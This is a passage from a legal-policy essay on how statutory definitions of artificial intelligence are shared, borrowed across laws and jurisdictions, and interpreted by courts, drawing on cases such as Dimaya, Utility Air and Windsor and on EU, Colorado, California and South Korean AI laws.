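| Armed Career Criminal Act | Its own wording | *Johnson* (2015) | Struck down |
| Federal sentencing guidelines, earlier wording | Same words as the Armed Career Criminal Act | *Beckles* (2017) | Challenge rejected |
| Immigration and Nationality Act | Reference to the criminal code | *Dimaya* (2018) | Struck down |
| Law on using guns in violent crimes | Nearly the same words as the criminal code | *Davis* (2019) | Struck down |

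The Court struck down the clause in the gun law even though that law had its own copy. The challenge to the sentencing guidelines failed because the Court held that the constitutional ban on vague laws does not apply to guidelines that only advise judges. By then the commission that writes the guidelines had deleted the clause, so the ruling concerned only the earlier wording. The Congressional Research Service's *High Court Strikes Down Provision of Crime of Violence Definition* pointed out that *Dimaya* reached well beyond deportation, narrowing numerous other statutes that incorporate the definition to impose heavier criminal or civil penalties.

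The government had argued that a vaguer definition was acceptable in immigration law because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices rejected this because deportation is a severe penalty. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, saw no good reason to give people less notice in civil cases in general than in criminal ones. A definition of AI that seems clear enough for a budget law may therefore face a strict test once another law attaches a serious civil penalty to it.

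AI definitions would probably pass that test more easily than the residual clauses did. In *Johnson* the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A judge who applies an AI definition examines a real system, so a phrase like "significant human oversight" in section 238(g) is probably not too vague. If a court struck down that phrase, every law that refers to section 238(g) could lose one of the definition's five formulations.

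### "Air pollutant": a broad definition meets a fixed trigger

The US Clean Air Act's general definition of "air pollutant" covers almost any substance that enters the outdoor air. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about exhaust from new cars, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the definition includes greenhouse gases. Under the part of the act that covers new cars, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether a pollutant endangers the public before it sets a standard, so the broad definition did little harm there.

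Other operative provisions use the term with a fixed trigger. Under the permit rules for factories and power stations, a site generally needs a permit if it can emit more than 100 or 250 tons of "any air pollutant" a year. That is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide, and the boilers of a large apartment building can produce it. The EPA estimated what would happen if it applied these thresholds to greenhouse gases:

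| | Without greenhouse gases | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits, per year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Administrative cost, per year | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sites that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Administrative cost, per year | $62 million | $21 billion |

To avoid this, the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not change a number set in a statute. It also held that "any air pollutant" in the permit rules need not include everything in the general definition, so the EPA had created the problem itself. Justice Scalia called that definition "a description of the universe of substances EPA may consider regulating". Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have read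 an exception into the kinds of site the rules covered instead of into "air pollutant".

The practical loss was small because the Court let the EPA limit greenhouse gases at sites that already needed a permit for other pollutants. By the agency's figures, those sites produced 83 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with 86 per cent for the sites its own plan would have covered. But seven years passed between the two rulings, and the solution depended on judges who were willing to let one definition vary within one statute. A broad AI definition would carry the same risk if lawmakers took it from a law that lets officials choose what to regulate and reused it in one that applies automatically, such as a tax on each AI system.

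The Court had already allowed such variation in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), decided the same day as *Massachusetts*. The Clean Air Act's performance standards defined "modification" as a change to a plant that increases its emissions, and the construction permit rules borrowed that definition by reference. The EPA measured the increase by the hour for the performance standards and by the year for permits. If a power company renovated a boiler that emits 0.1 tons an hour so that it could run for 6,000 hours a year instead of 4,000, the hourly rate would stay the same, and the renovation would not be a modification under the performance standards. But annual emissions would rise from 400 to 600 tons, which could make it a modification for permits.

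An appeals court held that a single definition must have a single reading. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying there was no "effectively irrebuttable" presumption that it must, and that the EPA could interpret the term to suit each programme. Justice Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion because he thought the express cross-reference strengthened the case for one meaning. Even so, a drafter who borrows a definition by reference cannot be certain that it will keep the same meaning in both laws.

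### "Marriage": one definition for every federal law

The Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 applied a single definition more widely than any AI statute has so far. It defined "marriage" as a union of one man and one woman in every act of Congress and every federal regulation. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,138 federal provisions in which marital status mattered.

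Edith Windsor had to pay $363,053 in estate tax when her wife died, which she would not have owed if her spouse had been a man. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the federal definition of marriage was unconstitutional because it denied same-sex couples equal liberty. The case was about tax, but the ruling also changed immigration, pension and bankruptcy law.

The Court objected to inequality, not to shared definitions. Still, Justice Kennedy contrasted the act with narrower federal rules on marriage, such as the rule denying immigration benefits to people who marry only to get them. Congress had written each of those rules to further a particular policy, while the 1996 definition applied to more than a thousand provisions with different purposes.

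Without a general definition, federal laws treated some marriages inconsistently for two years. A same-sex couple who married in New York and moved to Texas counted as married for federal income tax, which depended on where the wedding had taken place. But they generally could not get a spouse's Social Security pension, which depended on where they lived. Most of these differences ended in 2015, when the Court required every state to recognise such marriages, and in 2022 Congress enacted a new general definition. *Windsor* partly supports sharing a definition, because one ruling removed the same defect from a thousand provisions. That would have taken many cases if each law had contained its own definition.

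### "Personal data": the same words with a different reach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for the EU's own institutions, copies this definition, and the AI Act refers to it.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced each name with a code and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. A lower court annulled that finding.

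The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment on 4 September 2025. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, but that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify those people. The same comment could therefore be personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but not for Deloitte. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments.

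The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* notes that the Court treated its definition as essentially identical to the GDPR's, so the ruling matters for companies too. The ruling also carries over to the AI Act. A developer that trains a model on coded medical records may not be handling personal data under the GDPR or the AI Act, although the hospital that supplied them is. The Court kept one definition across several laws but made its coverage depend on who holds the data.

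In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write this approach into the GDPR. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of the Digital Omnibus package, presents the change as a clarification and would make matching changes to Regulation 2018/1725 where relevant. The proposal would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under one of them, quoted in PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, information is "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because somebody else can identify the person.

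The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the new definition. They argued in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that the changes "clearly go beyond" the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when coded data stops being personal, since that decision affects the scope of the whole law.

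The authorities' argument has merit for data that is passed on to others. In the SRB judgment, the Court recalled its earlier case law accepting that data can become personal if its holder passes it to someone able to identify people. One of the proposed sentences does more than restate the ruling, because under it a possible later recipient's ability to identify people would not make the data personal for the current holder.

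Member states sided with the authorities. A draft dated 20 February dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. France welcomed a later text because it kept the definition as the Court had most recently interpreted it (Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026)). The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 also keeps the current definition and adds wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)).

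Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position. By late August, its members had proposed more than 1,800 amendments and were divided over the definition, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers' digital simplification amendments show divide over privacy* (2026).

If the Council prevails, the definition will keep its 2016 wording, but it covers less than many regulators had assumed. A reader would not be able to tell this from the text of the AI Act.

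### Whether legislatures mean the same thing by the same words

Courts that insist on one meaning often assume that a legislature uses words consistently. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman tested this assumption in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013) by surveying 137 US congressional staff who draft laws, from both parties and both chambers. More than nine in ten said that drafters aim to give a term the same meaning throughout a single statute. Fewer than one in ten said that drafters often or always intend this across statutes on unrelated subjects.

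The gap exists partly because separate committees write most laws, each with its own staff and habits, and drafters in one committee have little reason to check how another has used a word. The study relies on what staff said about their work rather than on a comparison of the laws they wrote, but the staff had no obvious motive to make Congress look less consistent than it is.

The Supreme Court compares statutes freely. In *Cracking the Whole Code Rule* (2021), Anita Krishnakumar examined 532 statutory cases from about twelve and a half years of the Court under Chief Justice Roberts. Most of the justices' comparisons were between statutes with no explicit connection, and nearly a third were between statutes on entirely unrelated subjects. Some concerned ordinary phrases such as "because of", whose meaning depends heavily on context.

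Both studies are evidence against interpreting two AI definitions the same way merely because they share the word "infers". They are less relevant when one law expressly cites another's definition, because the drafter chose to cite it. But the drafter may have wanted only a ready-made definition, without intending the law to follow every later ruling on it.

### Agencies after *Loper Bright*

Until 2024, US agencies had more freedom to adapt a badly fitting definition. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. Four in five of Gluck and Bressman's respondents knew the doctrine by name, so some drafters probably left gaps expecting agencies to fill them. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now determine a statute's best meaning themselves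 and may treat the agency's view only as persuasive.

The Court accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to give meaning to a particular term, but it rejected the assumption that Congress does so whenever a term is ambiguous. Garcia and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that lawmakers can no longer leave it to agencies to get definitions right.

Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, a court's ruling on a shared definition may more easily affect other laws. Suppose the Senate's layoff-reporting bill became law and the Labor Department decided that "artificial intelligence" included agents that set their own subgoals. Under *Chevron*, a court could have upheld that reading as reasonable for layoff reports without deciding what 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) means elsewhere. Now the court would have to decide for itself what the definition means, and lawyers could cite its decision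 under every other law that refers to the same paragraph.

After *Loper Bright*, an agency would also find a case like *Duke Energy* harder to win. A court could still let one definition vary between programmes, but it would need to find the reason in the statute itself, not in the agency's preference. *Loper Bright* applies only to federal courts, though. State courts have their own rules on deference to agencies, and many American laws that impose duties on private users of AI are state or city laws.

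### One AI definition in the federal inventories

Officials usually apply a definition without court review. A December 2020 executive order required most federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, based on the definition in section 238(g), and Congress enacted a similar requirement in 2022.

In 2024, the White House budget office issued a memorandum to agencies on how to interpret that definition. Under the memorandum, no system is too simple to count as AI, even if its model has very few parameters, but a system whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules does not count. A 2025 memorandum kept this approach. The wage regression is therefore AI under the American guidance, while the hospital's fixed rules engine is not. Under the Commission's guidelines, it is unclear whether the regression counts, partly because it is simple, which is irrelevant under the American guidance.

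The GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that only five had given complete information for each one. Some inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In February 2024, the GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but that officials had told auditors one of them was not AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them, but did not check whether they met the definition.

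A later GAO audit, published in July 2025, reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI accounted for 282 of the 2024 uses, up from 32 in 2023. Agencies were using more AI, but the guidance on what to count had also changed between the two inventories, so the increase partly reflects how agencies applied the definition.

A mistaken entry in an inventory does little harm, because an official can delete it the next year. These agencies also had a common definition, central guidance and no fine to avoid. But if a law used the same definition to impose a duty on companies, they would have less help and more reason to resolve doubts in their own favour.

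### What courts have said about AI definitions

No court appears to have decided a case by interpreting one of the main legal definitions of AI. Many of the laws that use these definitions either give instructions to agencies or impose duties that took effect only recently, so few people have had both a reason and an opportunity to sue. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems used in employment do not apply until December 2027.

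The closest American example is *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court unanimously adopted a narrow reading of a 1991 definition of an automatic telephone dialling system. The Court relied mainly on grammar, but it also observed that the broad reading would cover almost every modern mobile phone. A judge might narrow a definition of AI for the same reason if a company showed that, read literally, it covered spreadsheets. That would be sensible in a law that restricts dangerous systems. But if a hiring law shared the definition and the court gave it the same meaning in both laws, the ruling could also exclude the simple scoring formulas that the hiring law was meant to cover.

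## Definitions carried from one legal system to another

Each court in those cases was interpreting a definition for its own legal system. Phrases such as "infers" and "machine-based system" now also appear in the laws of jurisdictions that share no court, so a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is not binding in Colorado or South Korea. Comparative lawyers call a rule or definition that moves between legal systems a *legal transplant*, and for fifty years they have argued about whether anything besides the wording carries over.

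### Three views of what moves

The legal historian Alan Watson started the modern debate with *Legal Transplants* (1974), in which he denied that laws usually grow out of the society they govern. One of his examples is a set of rules on married couples' property that passed from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. On this view, lawyers borrow so much because they have to argue from authority and prefer an established rule to one they have just invented. The OECD's definition of AI appeals to legislative committees short of time for the same reason.

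Watson had little patience with the idea that different habits of thought are an obstacle. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had said that English and Scottish lawyers approached the same contract rules with opposite assumptions. Watson found this too academic, because practising lawyers and businesspeople notice only that the rules differ, which often irritates them.

Legrand, in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, replies that legal transplants are impossible. On this account, a rule consists of words together with the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them. That meaning depends on assumptions the lawyers absorbed from their education, language and history, often without noticing. A legal system that borrows the words does not acquire those assumptions, so it ends up with a different rule.

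In *Legal Irritants*, Gunther Teubner (1998) examines the principle of good faith, which a 1993 EU directive brought into British consumer contract law. German judges and professors had turned good faith into an elaborate system of doctrines, while British judges had called it "unworkable in practice". Teubner expected British judges to develop their own version from the facts of particular kinds of contract, rather than reject the principle or apply it in the German way, and to change their style of reasoning as they did so. He therefore calls a foreign rule an "irritant", because it changes in its new surroundings and changes them too. The effect is strongest where the law is closely tied to some other part of society, such as the way a country's businesses deal with each other.

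| View | What to expect of a definition of AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The wording spreads easily, even between countries with little in common | Legislatures mostly write their own definitions |
| Legrand | Lawyers in each country give the same words different meanings | Courts in several countries reach the same results for the same reasons |
| Teubner | Meanings diverge, and the receiving country's law changes around the words | The definition settles in and nothing near it changes |

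Watson and Legrand disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, quotes Watson's concession that a transplanted rule "may equally operate to different effect in the two societies". Watson was mainly interested in whether the receiving society had the rule, not in how it worked there. Legrand calls transplants "impossible" largely because he counts local meaning as part of the rule. An employer that operates in two countries cares more about whether the same hiring tool is covered in both than about whether the rule is "the same".

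Teubner points out that many legal transfers between Western countries have gone smoothly, and Legrand also has to explain why. If lawyers' assumptions differ but lead to the same result in nearly every case, the difference may hardly matter to an employer, even if it matters a great deal to a philosopher of law.

### A study of 49 countries

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of legal transplants is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), published in the European Economic Review in 2003. In it, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard sorted 49 countries by how they acquired their formal legal order, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten "origins", such as France and England, developed their law largely for themselves. The other 39 received it from abroad.

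The study counted 11 of those 39 as receptive, because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had a population that already knew its basic principles. Japan adapted the law it borrowed. Early drafts of its civil code followed French law, and the final code followed mainly German law but left room for local custom. The other 28 were unreceptive. Colombia, for instance, copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and its legislators made the few changes without understanding how they might affect business.

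The study measured how well legal institutions work with a weighted sum of five scores, each from zero to ten. The scores covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, a low risk of expropriation, and a low risk of broken contracts. The weights ranged from about 0.35 to 0.58. A country with the top score on all five would get about 22, and the average was 16.

Unreceptive countries scored about 3 points lower than origin countries after the study controlled for legal family and OECD membership, equivalent to a drop of 1.4 in each of the five scores. Receptive countries scored as well as origin countries. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law was English, French or German, and the result held when the study used a different set of scores from 1997–98.

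The study also found that the receptive and unreceptive countries differed in how well their institutions worked, but not significantly in the written protections they gave shareholders and creditors. This finding bears more directly on definitions because it is some evidence that similar wording can have very different practical value, which all three theorists could accept.

The study cannot show whether a single definition kept its meaning, because it gives each country one label for its whole legal order and measures courts and corruption in general. Many of the unreceptive countries were also colonies, and colonial rule damaged institutions in ways unrelated to borrowed codes. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt finds the study more convincing than earlier work that ranked countries by legal family, but warns that numerical scores for legal systems can hide bias. Such scores also reveal little about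 how lawyers use a rule once it is enacted.

The study is hard to apply to AI definitions, as South Korea shows. It classifies the country as unreceptive because Japan imposed its legal codes there during colonial rule. A century later, South Korea's own legislature chose and reworked a definition of AI, so the earlier classification does not predict how well that definition will work.

The study's idea of receptiveness is still useful for judging a borrowed definition. Berkowitz and colleagues counted a country as receptive if it made an informed choice among alternatives, for example after comparing several countries' laws, even if it did not change the foreign text. The California committee that set out twelve competing definitions before recommending one for AB 2885 came close to this, unlike a drafter who copies the same words because another bill used them.

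### The OECD wording in five laws

Before any legislature took up the OECD's definition of AI, the OECD had adapted it from a computer science textbook. Sun and colleagues show that the OECD lost a distinction in doing so. The textbook separates an abstract description of what an agent does from the program and machine that do it. The OECD's 2019 working paper merged the two, describing an AI system as sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" between them, and added that the sensors and actuators could be human.

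Under that description, a credit-scoring program and the bank staff who act on its scores form one system. The EU AI Act needs to treat them separately. The program is the system, the bank is its deployer, and the staff may be the people who oversee it. Combining them was harmless in a policy paper, but in the Act it would have made it impossible to say who owes which duty.

The table follows the wording into five binding texts.

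| Text | Main changes to the OECD's wording | Companion terms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Moves autonomy into the main sentence; makes adaptiveness optional | "Provider", "deployer", "high-risk", "intended purpose" | Recitals; Commission guidelines |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Almost none | Few; its duties fall on states | Explanatory report |
| Colorado's AI act, as enacted in 2024 | Drops autonomy and adaptiveness | "Developer", "deployer", "high-risk", "consequential decision" | None from the OECD or EU |
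| California, AB 2885 (2024) | Adds "engineered or"; drops the list of outputs and adaptiveness | Left to each law that uses it | Committee analysis |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Says "AI-based" instead of "machine-based", and defines AI separately by human abilities | "High-impact AI", "AI business operator", "user" | The science ministry's own guidelines |

The EU and the OECD borrowed from each other in defining AI, which none of the three theories describes well. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included "content" among a system's outputs, two years before the OECD added the word. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD shaped its revision partly to support alignment with the EU's law, while the EU was moving towards the OECD's text.

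The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the EU, drew up a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy and opened it for signature in September 2024. It kept the OECD's two-sentence definition almost word for word. This was workable because the treaty places its duties on governments and largely lets them decide how to carry them out. The treaty's explanatory report adds that countries may specify the definition further in their own law, so national definitions may still differ.

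Colorado's 2024 act kept "infers", "explicit or implicit" and the list of outputs, but added its own terms. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about such things as jobs, housing or loans. The act excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other everyday tools from the high-risk category unless they played such a role in a consequential decision. The drafters evidently worried that the borrowed definition was too broad, and they used the separate term "high-risk" to address this.

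Colorado did not adopt the EU's exclusion for systems based on rules written only by people. If Rumman Chowdhury is right that Colorado's definition covers rule-based techniques, the hospital's fixed-rule scheduler was an AI system in Colorado but is not one in the EU.

The word "engineered" has been used for different purposes in different definitions of AI. California took it from the US standards institute NIST, and Sun and colleagues note that NIST cites the ISO/IEC 22989 standard as one source of its definition. Christine Custis (in Custis and colleagues) suggests that the standard's phrase might include the human parts of a system as well as the machine, whereas California's committee had living cells in mind. A California court that looked up the word's history would find two different reasons for using it and no agreed meaning.

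*South Korea.* The Korean act defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. It defines an "AI system" as a system based on AI that infers outputs for given objectives, in words close to the OECD's. A program must therefore meet a test of human likeness, which the OECD deliberately left out, before the wording borrowed from the OECD applies. A company could argue that its wage formula imitates no human ability, which would be irrelevant in the EU.

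The two laws also differ in their related terms, which a company would miss if it compared only their definitions of "AI system". The act counts hiring among its high-impact uses, as the EU does. But it places most duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it, and an employer that only uses a screening tool it bought may count as a "user" with few duties of its own. In the EU the same employer would be a deployer.

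Small edits to the OECD's clause on autonomy have changed its meaning. The OECD's second sentence, that "different AI systems vary" in autonomy, excludes nothing. The AI Act moved the idea into the definition itself, and the Commission now reads it as requiring every system to have some independence. California defined an AI system as one that "varies in its level of autonomy". Taken literally, this excludes a program whose autonomy never changes, such as a chatbot that always waits for a question. Courts are unlikely to accept this reading, which is possible only because the drafters shortened the OECD's sentence. Colorado avoided the problem by leaving autonomy out of its definition.

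### Whether guidance travels with a definition

The OECD's March 2024 explanatory memorandum on its revised definition and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines both explain the wording in detail. Neither binds any court, but courts have some reason to consult them, more in some jurisdictions than in others.

The EU's Court of Justice has the best reason to read both the Commission's guidelines and the OECD's explanation of its definition, because the Commission helps enforce the AI Act and, under recital 12, the Act's definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The OECD presents its definition as covering systems from the simple to the complex and says that lawmakers may need to add criteria to narrow it for a particular context. Sun and colleagues quote the OECD's description of AI models as including "various kinds of input-output functions".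 A wage regression is such a function, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that it may be too simple to count, so a court could not follow both.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report refers readers to the OECD memorandum for more detail. Courts often use explanatory reports to interpret treaties, so a judge applying the convention can reasonably consult the memorandum. The report provides no similar basis for following the Commission's guidelines, which were written later.

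The case for following the OECD memorandum or the Commission's guidelines is weaker in the United States. Custis notes that judges apply the statute in front of them and not necessarily the OECD's language (Custis and colleagues). As a rule of thumb, American courts presume that a legislature that copies another jurisdiction's law also adopts the settled meaning that courts there had already given it. But Colorado and California enacted their definitions in 2024, before any court had interpreted the words. The Commission's guidelines came later, so neither legislature can have relied on them. The OECD memorandum came earlier, but it is not a court decision, and neither definition mentions it.

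A judge could still use the memorandum much like a technical dictionary, as evidence of what informed people meant by "infers". It is least useful on questions of liability, because the OECD wrote that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility for AI systems". California courts are most likely to need help with those questions, since AB 316 put the state's version of the definition into a law on liability.

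It also doesn't reliably distinguish a model from a system. Sun and colleagues count five accounts of "AI model" in it. In one, the model predicts what will happen and the rest of the system chooses an action. In another, which covers some systems that learn by trial and error, the model chooses the action itself. If a warehouse robot of that kind injured someone, lawyers for the model's maker and the robot's maker could each find a passage that helps their client.

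Companies may do more than courts to carry guidance from one legal system to another. A software firm that sells in the EU and Colorado will probably classify its products once, using the European Commission's guidelines because they are the most detailed document available. That is sensible where the Commission's reading is broader than Colorado's definition. But if the firm treats its scoring formula as "not AI" in Colorado because the guidelines might exclude it in the EU, it is relying on an exclusion that Colorado never enacted.

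### Which view fits so far

Weitzel describes the EU Act's definition as the most common one, and it has reached countries with very different legal traditions. Watson's account, which emphasises lawyers' respect for authority, explains this spread well, but not completely. International firms save money when definitions match, and Nathan Walker, in Custis and colleagues, records that the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, has recommended the OECD's definition to lawmakers. Teubner criticised Watson for neglecting this kind of outside pressure.

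Teubner's account best fits what happens after a definition is borrowed, because in each case local law changed the definition or added something around it. Colorado added a list of exclusions, South Korea put a test of human likeness in front of the borrowed clause, and the EU turned an observation about autonomy into a requirement. Legrand would also expect the meanings to diverge, but most of the differences so far are visible in the wording of the statutes and can be explained without a theory of unconscious legal culture. The exception is the Colorado scheduler, where nearly the same words seem to produce opposite answers in Colorado and the EU. That contrast depends on one commentator's reading and on an exclusion in the EU's preamble.

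There is no evidence yet for Teubner's bolder claim that a foreign rule transforms the law around it. The record consists of five texts, all less than three years old, and officials' and scholars' interpretations of them. A real test would require courts in two countries to decide whether the same simple hiring formula "infers". If a Korean court and a German court both said yes for similar reasons, that would be hard to reconcile with Legrand's view. If they disagreed, it would still be hard to tell whether the cause was legal culture or only the different companion terms.

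## The case for one definition, and ways to limit its risks

A firm that sells the same hiring tool in Germany, Colorado and South Korea has to check whether it counts as AI under three definitions, and the answers may differ. Even within one state, the firm has to repeat the check for every law with its own definition. The case for a single definition rests on four premises: separate definitions raise compliance costs, they open gaps that firms can exploit, a shared definition becomes clearer as people interpret it, and a broad definition does little harm if each law narrows it.

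### Compliance costs

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 2885's author, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that without a shared definition, innovators could face rules that differ "between, or even within, major global markets". In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of seventeen member states' comments on the EU's draft AI Act, Portugal similarly asked for definitions compatible with those in other instruments, to help authorities cooperate at home and abroad. Slovakia wanted closer links between the Act's definition and EU law on financial markets, because legal certainty may encourage investment.

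Suppose a firm has 20 products and five laws might apply to each. With five definitions, the firm has to decide 100 times whether a product is AI. A single definition reduces that to 20, a saving of 80 per cent. But if each law also has a companion term such as "high-risk", the firm has 100 more decisions to make either way, so the total falls only from 200 to 120, or by 40 per cent. Most decisions about whether a product is AI are also quick, since a chatbot, for example, is AI under any of the common definitions. The main saving is in lawyers' time on borderline products, which nobody seems to have measured. The California committee's analysis gives no cost figures.

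A shared definition has a clearer advantage for statistics. The committee quotes a Congressional Research Service warning that different definitions of AI research may lead to significantly different findings about competition and investment. If two agencies count AI projects by different rules, adding their figures together gives an unreliable total.

### Gaps between laws

Bauer-Kahan also argued that conflicting definitions create loopholes. For example, a company could claim an AI tax credit for its ranking software and tell the labour department that the same software is ordinary statistics. Both statements can be true if the two laws define AI differently, but under a shared definition one must be false, and the company's tax filing is evidence against it. This is the best argument for uniformity, because firms have reason to interpret vague words in whichever way benefits them. However,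 it depends on the two agencies sharing information, which tax secrecy may prevent.

However, two laws with different boundaries don't necessarily leave a gap. A law on catastrophic risk that ignores a hiring formula has not missed anything. A shared definition can also fail everywhere at once. Suppose each of five definitions has a 10 per cent chance of containing a loophole that fits a given product, and the chances are independent:

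| | Five separate definitions | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of laws the product escapes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it escapes at least one | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that it escapes all five | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

Separate drafting produces more loopholes, but a firm that escapes one law is usually still covered by the others. With shared drafting, a firm that finds the loophole escapes all five, though a legislature that notices can close it with a single amendment. The figures exaggerate the contrast, because drafters who write "separate" definitions often copy each other's wording, including any loopholes. Which pattern is worse depends on whether the laws protect the same people. A rejected job applicant who loses protection under one law may still have it under another, but not if both laws use the same definition.

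### A text that becomes clearer with use

A definition that many laws share gets more readers, and some of them find faults. When the seventeen governments reviewed the draft AI Act's definition, Poland proposed adding "goals defined by a self-contained algorithm" to the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD dropped two years later. Later drafters can also build on earlier work. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a bill to stop companies from blaming their AI for harm, it could quote AB 2885's definition instead of writing a new one.

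Attention to a definition makes it clearer only if somebody with authority answers the questions people raise. During the European Commission's consultation on the definition, industry representatives repeatedly asked whether logistic regression counts as AI. The Commission then published long guidelines, but Poretschkin found in 2026 that practitioners and regulators were still unsure. A court could end the doubt, but a clearer definition would not necessarily suit each law better.

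### Breadth that other terms narrow

California's committee relied on the last premise when it endorsed AB 2885. It wanted a definition that covered as many technologies, and so protected as many Californians, as possible. Workplace Privacy Report, a law blog, says the legislature sees the definition as broad enough to cover every conceivable use of AI while still excluding biological organisms. The blog expects the legislature to keep using this definition.

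The design is sound in principle, as the cost-of-error model showed. But legislators have to remember the filter every time, and some European governments did not want to depend on one. The draft AI Act confined its heaviest duties to high-risk systems, yet Poland, Slovakia, Czechia and Denmark wanted a narrower definition. Denmark complained in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft covered common statistical systems that had "been around for decades". One good reason for caution is that a filter can change. The draft let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, and each addition could extend the heaviest duties to old software that the definition already covered.

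In the closing essay of the handbook by Garcia and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia writes that if companion terms decide who has a duty, in some cases they "may be sufficient on their own". The better these terms work as filters, the less the shared definition contributes. It still provides a useful common vocabulary, but that hardly justifies accepting much risk.

### Six ways to write one law

The choice is easier to judge with actual wording. Suppose a state wants employers to tell job applicants when software helped to decide their applications. The state already has a Research Act, which defines "artificial intelligence" in AB 2885's words to decide who can get research grants. The simplest course is a dynamic reference:

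> "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning given in section 2 of the Research Act, as amended from time to time. An employer that uses artificial intelligence to decide a job application must tell the applicant.

Williams and Winters, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, want laws to use terms specific to each risk, by naming a type of technology, a setting or a harm. Their examples include a ban on chatbots that conduct therapy, and a requirement that developers test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them. When a law needs an umbrella term, they prefer "automated systems" to "AI", which they call a marketing term.

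> "Applicant-ranking tool" means software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants, by any technique. An employer that uses an applicant-ranking tool to decide a job application must tell the applicant.

Part of Williams and Winters' argument is political. They say a bill about "AI" turns into a vote on technological progress, and legislators worry that they will block a cure for cancer. A bill about therapy chatbots avoids this problem. But similar products can fall into different categories. Williams and Winters' own list puts agents that set individual prices under generative AI, and retailers' personalised pricing algorithms under automated decision systems. A law written for one category could miss a product that does the same job in the other. The purpose-built term in New York City's hiring law has already left a gap.

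*No definition of AI.* Garcia's essay recommends that drafters first ask whether the law's aims depend on AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception all existed before it. A *technology-neutral rule* regulates the conduct or the harm, whatever tool was involved:

> An employer must tell each applicant it rejects the main reasons for the decision, however it reached that decision.

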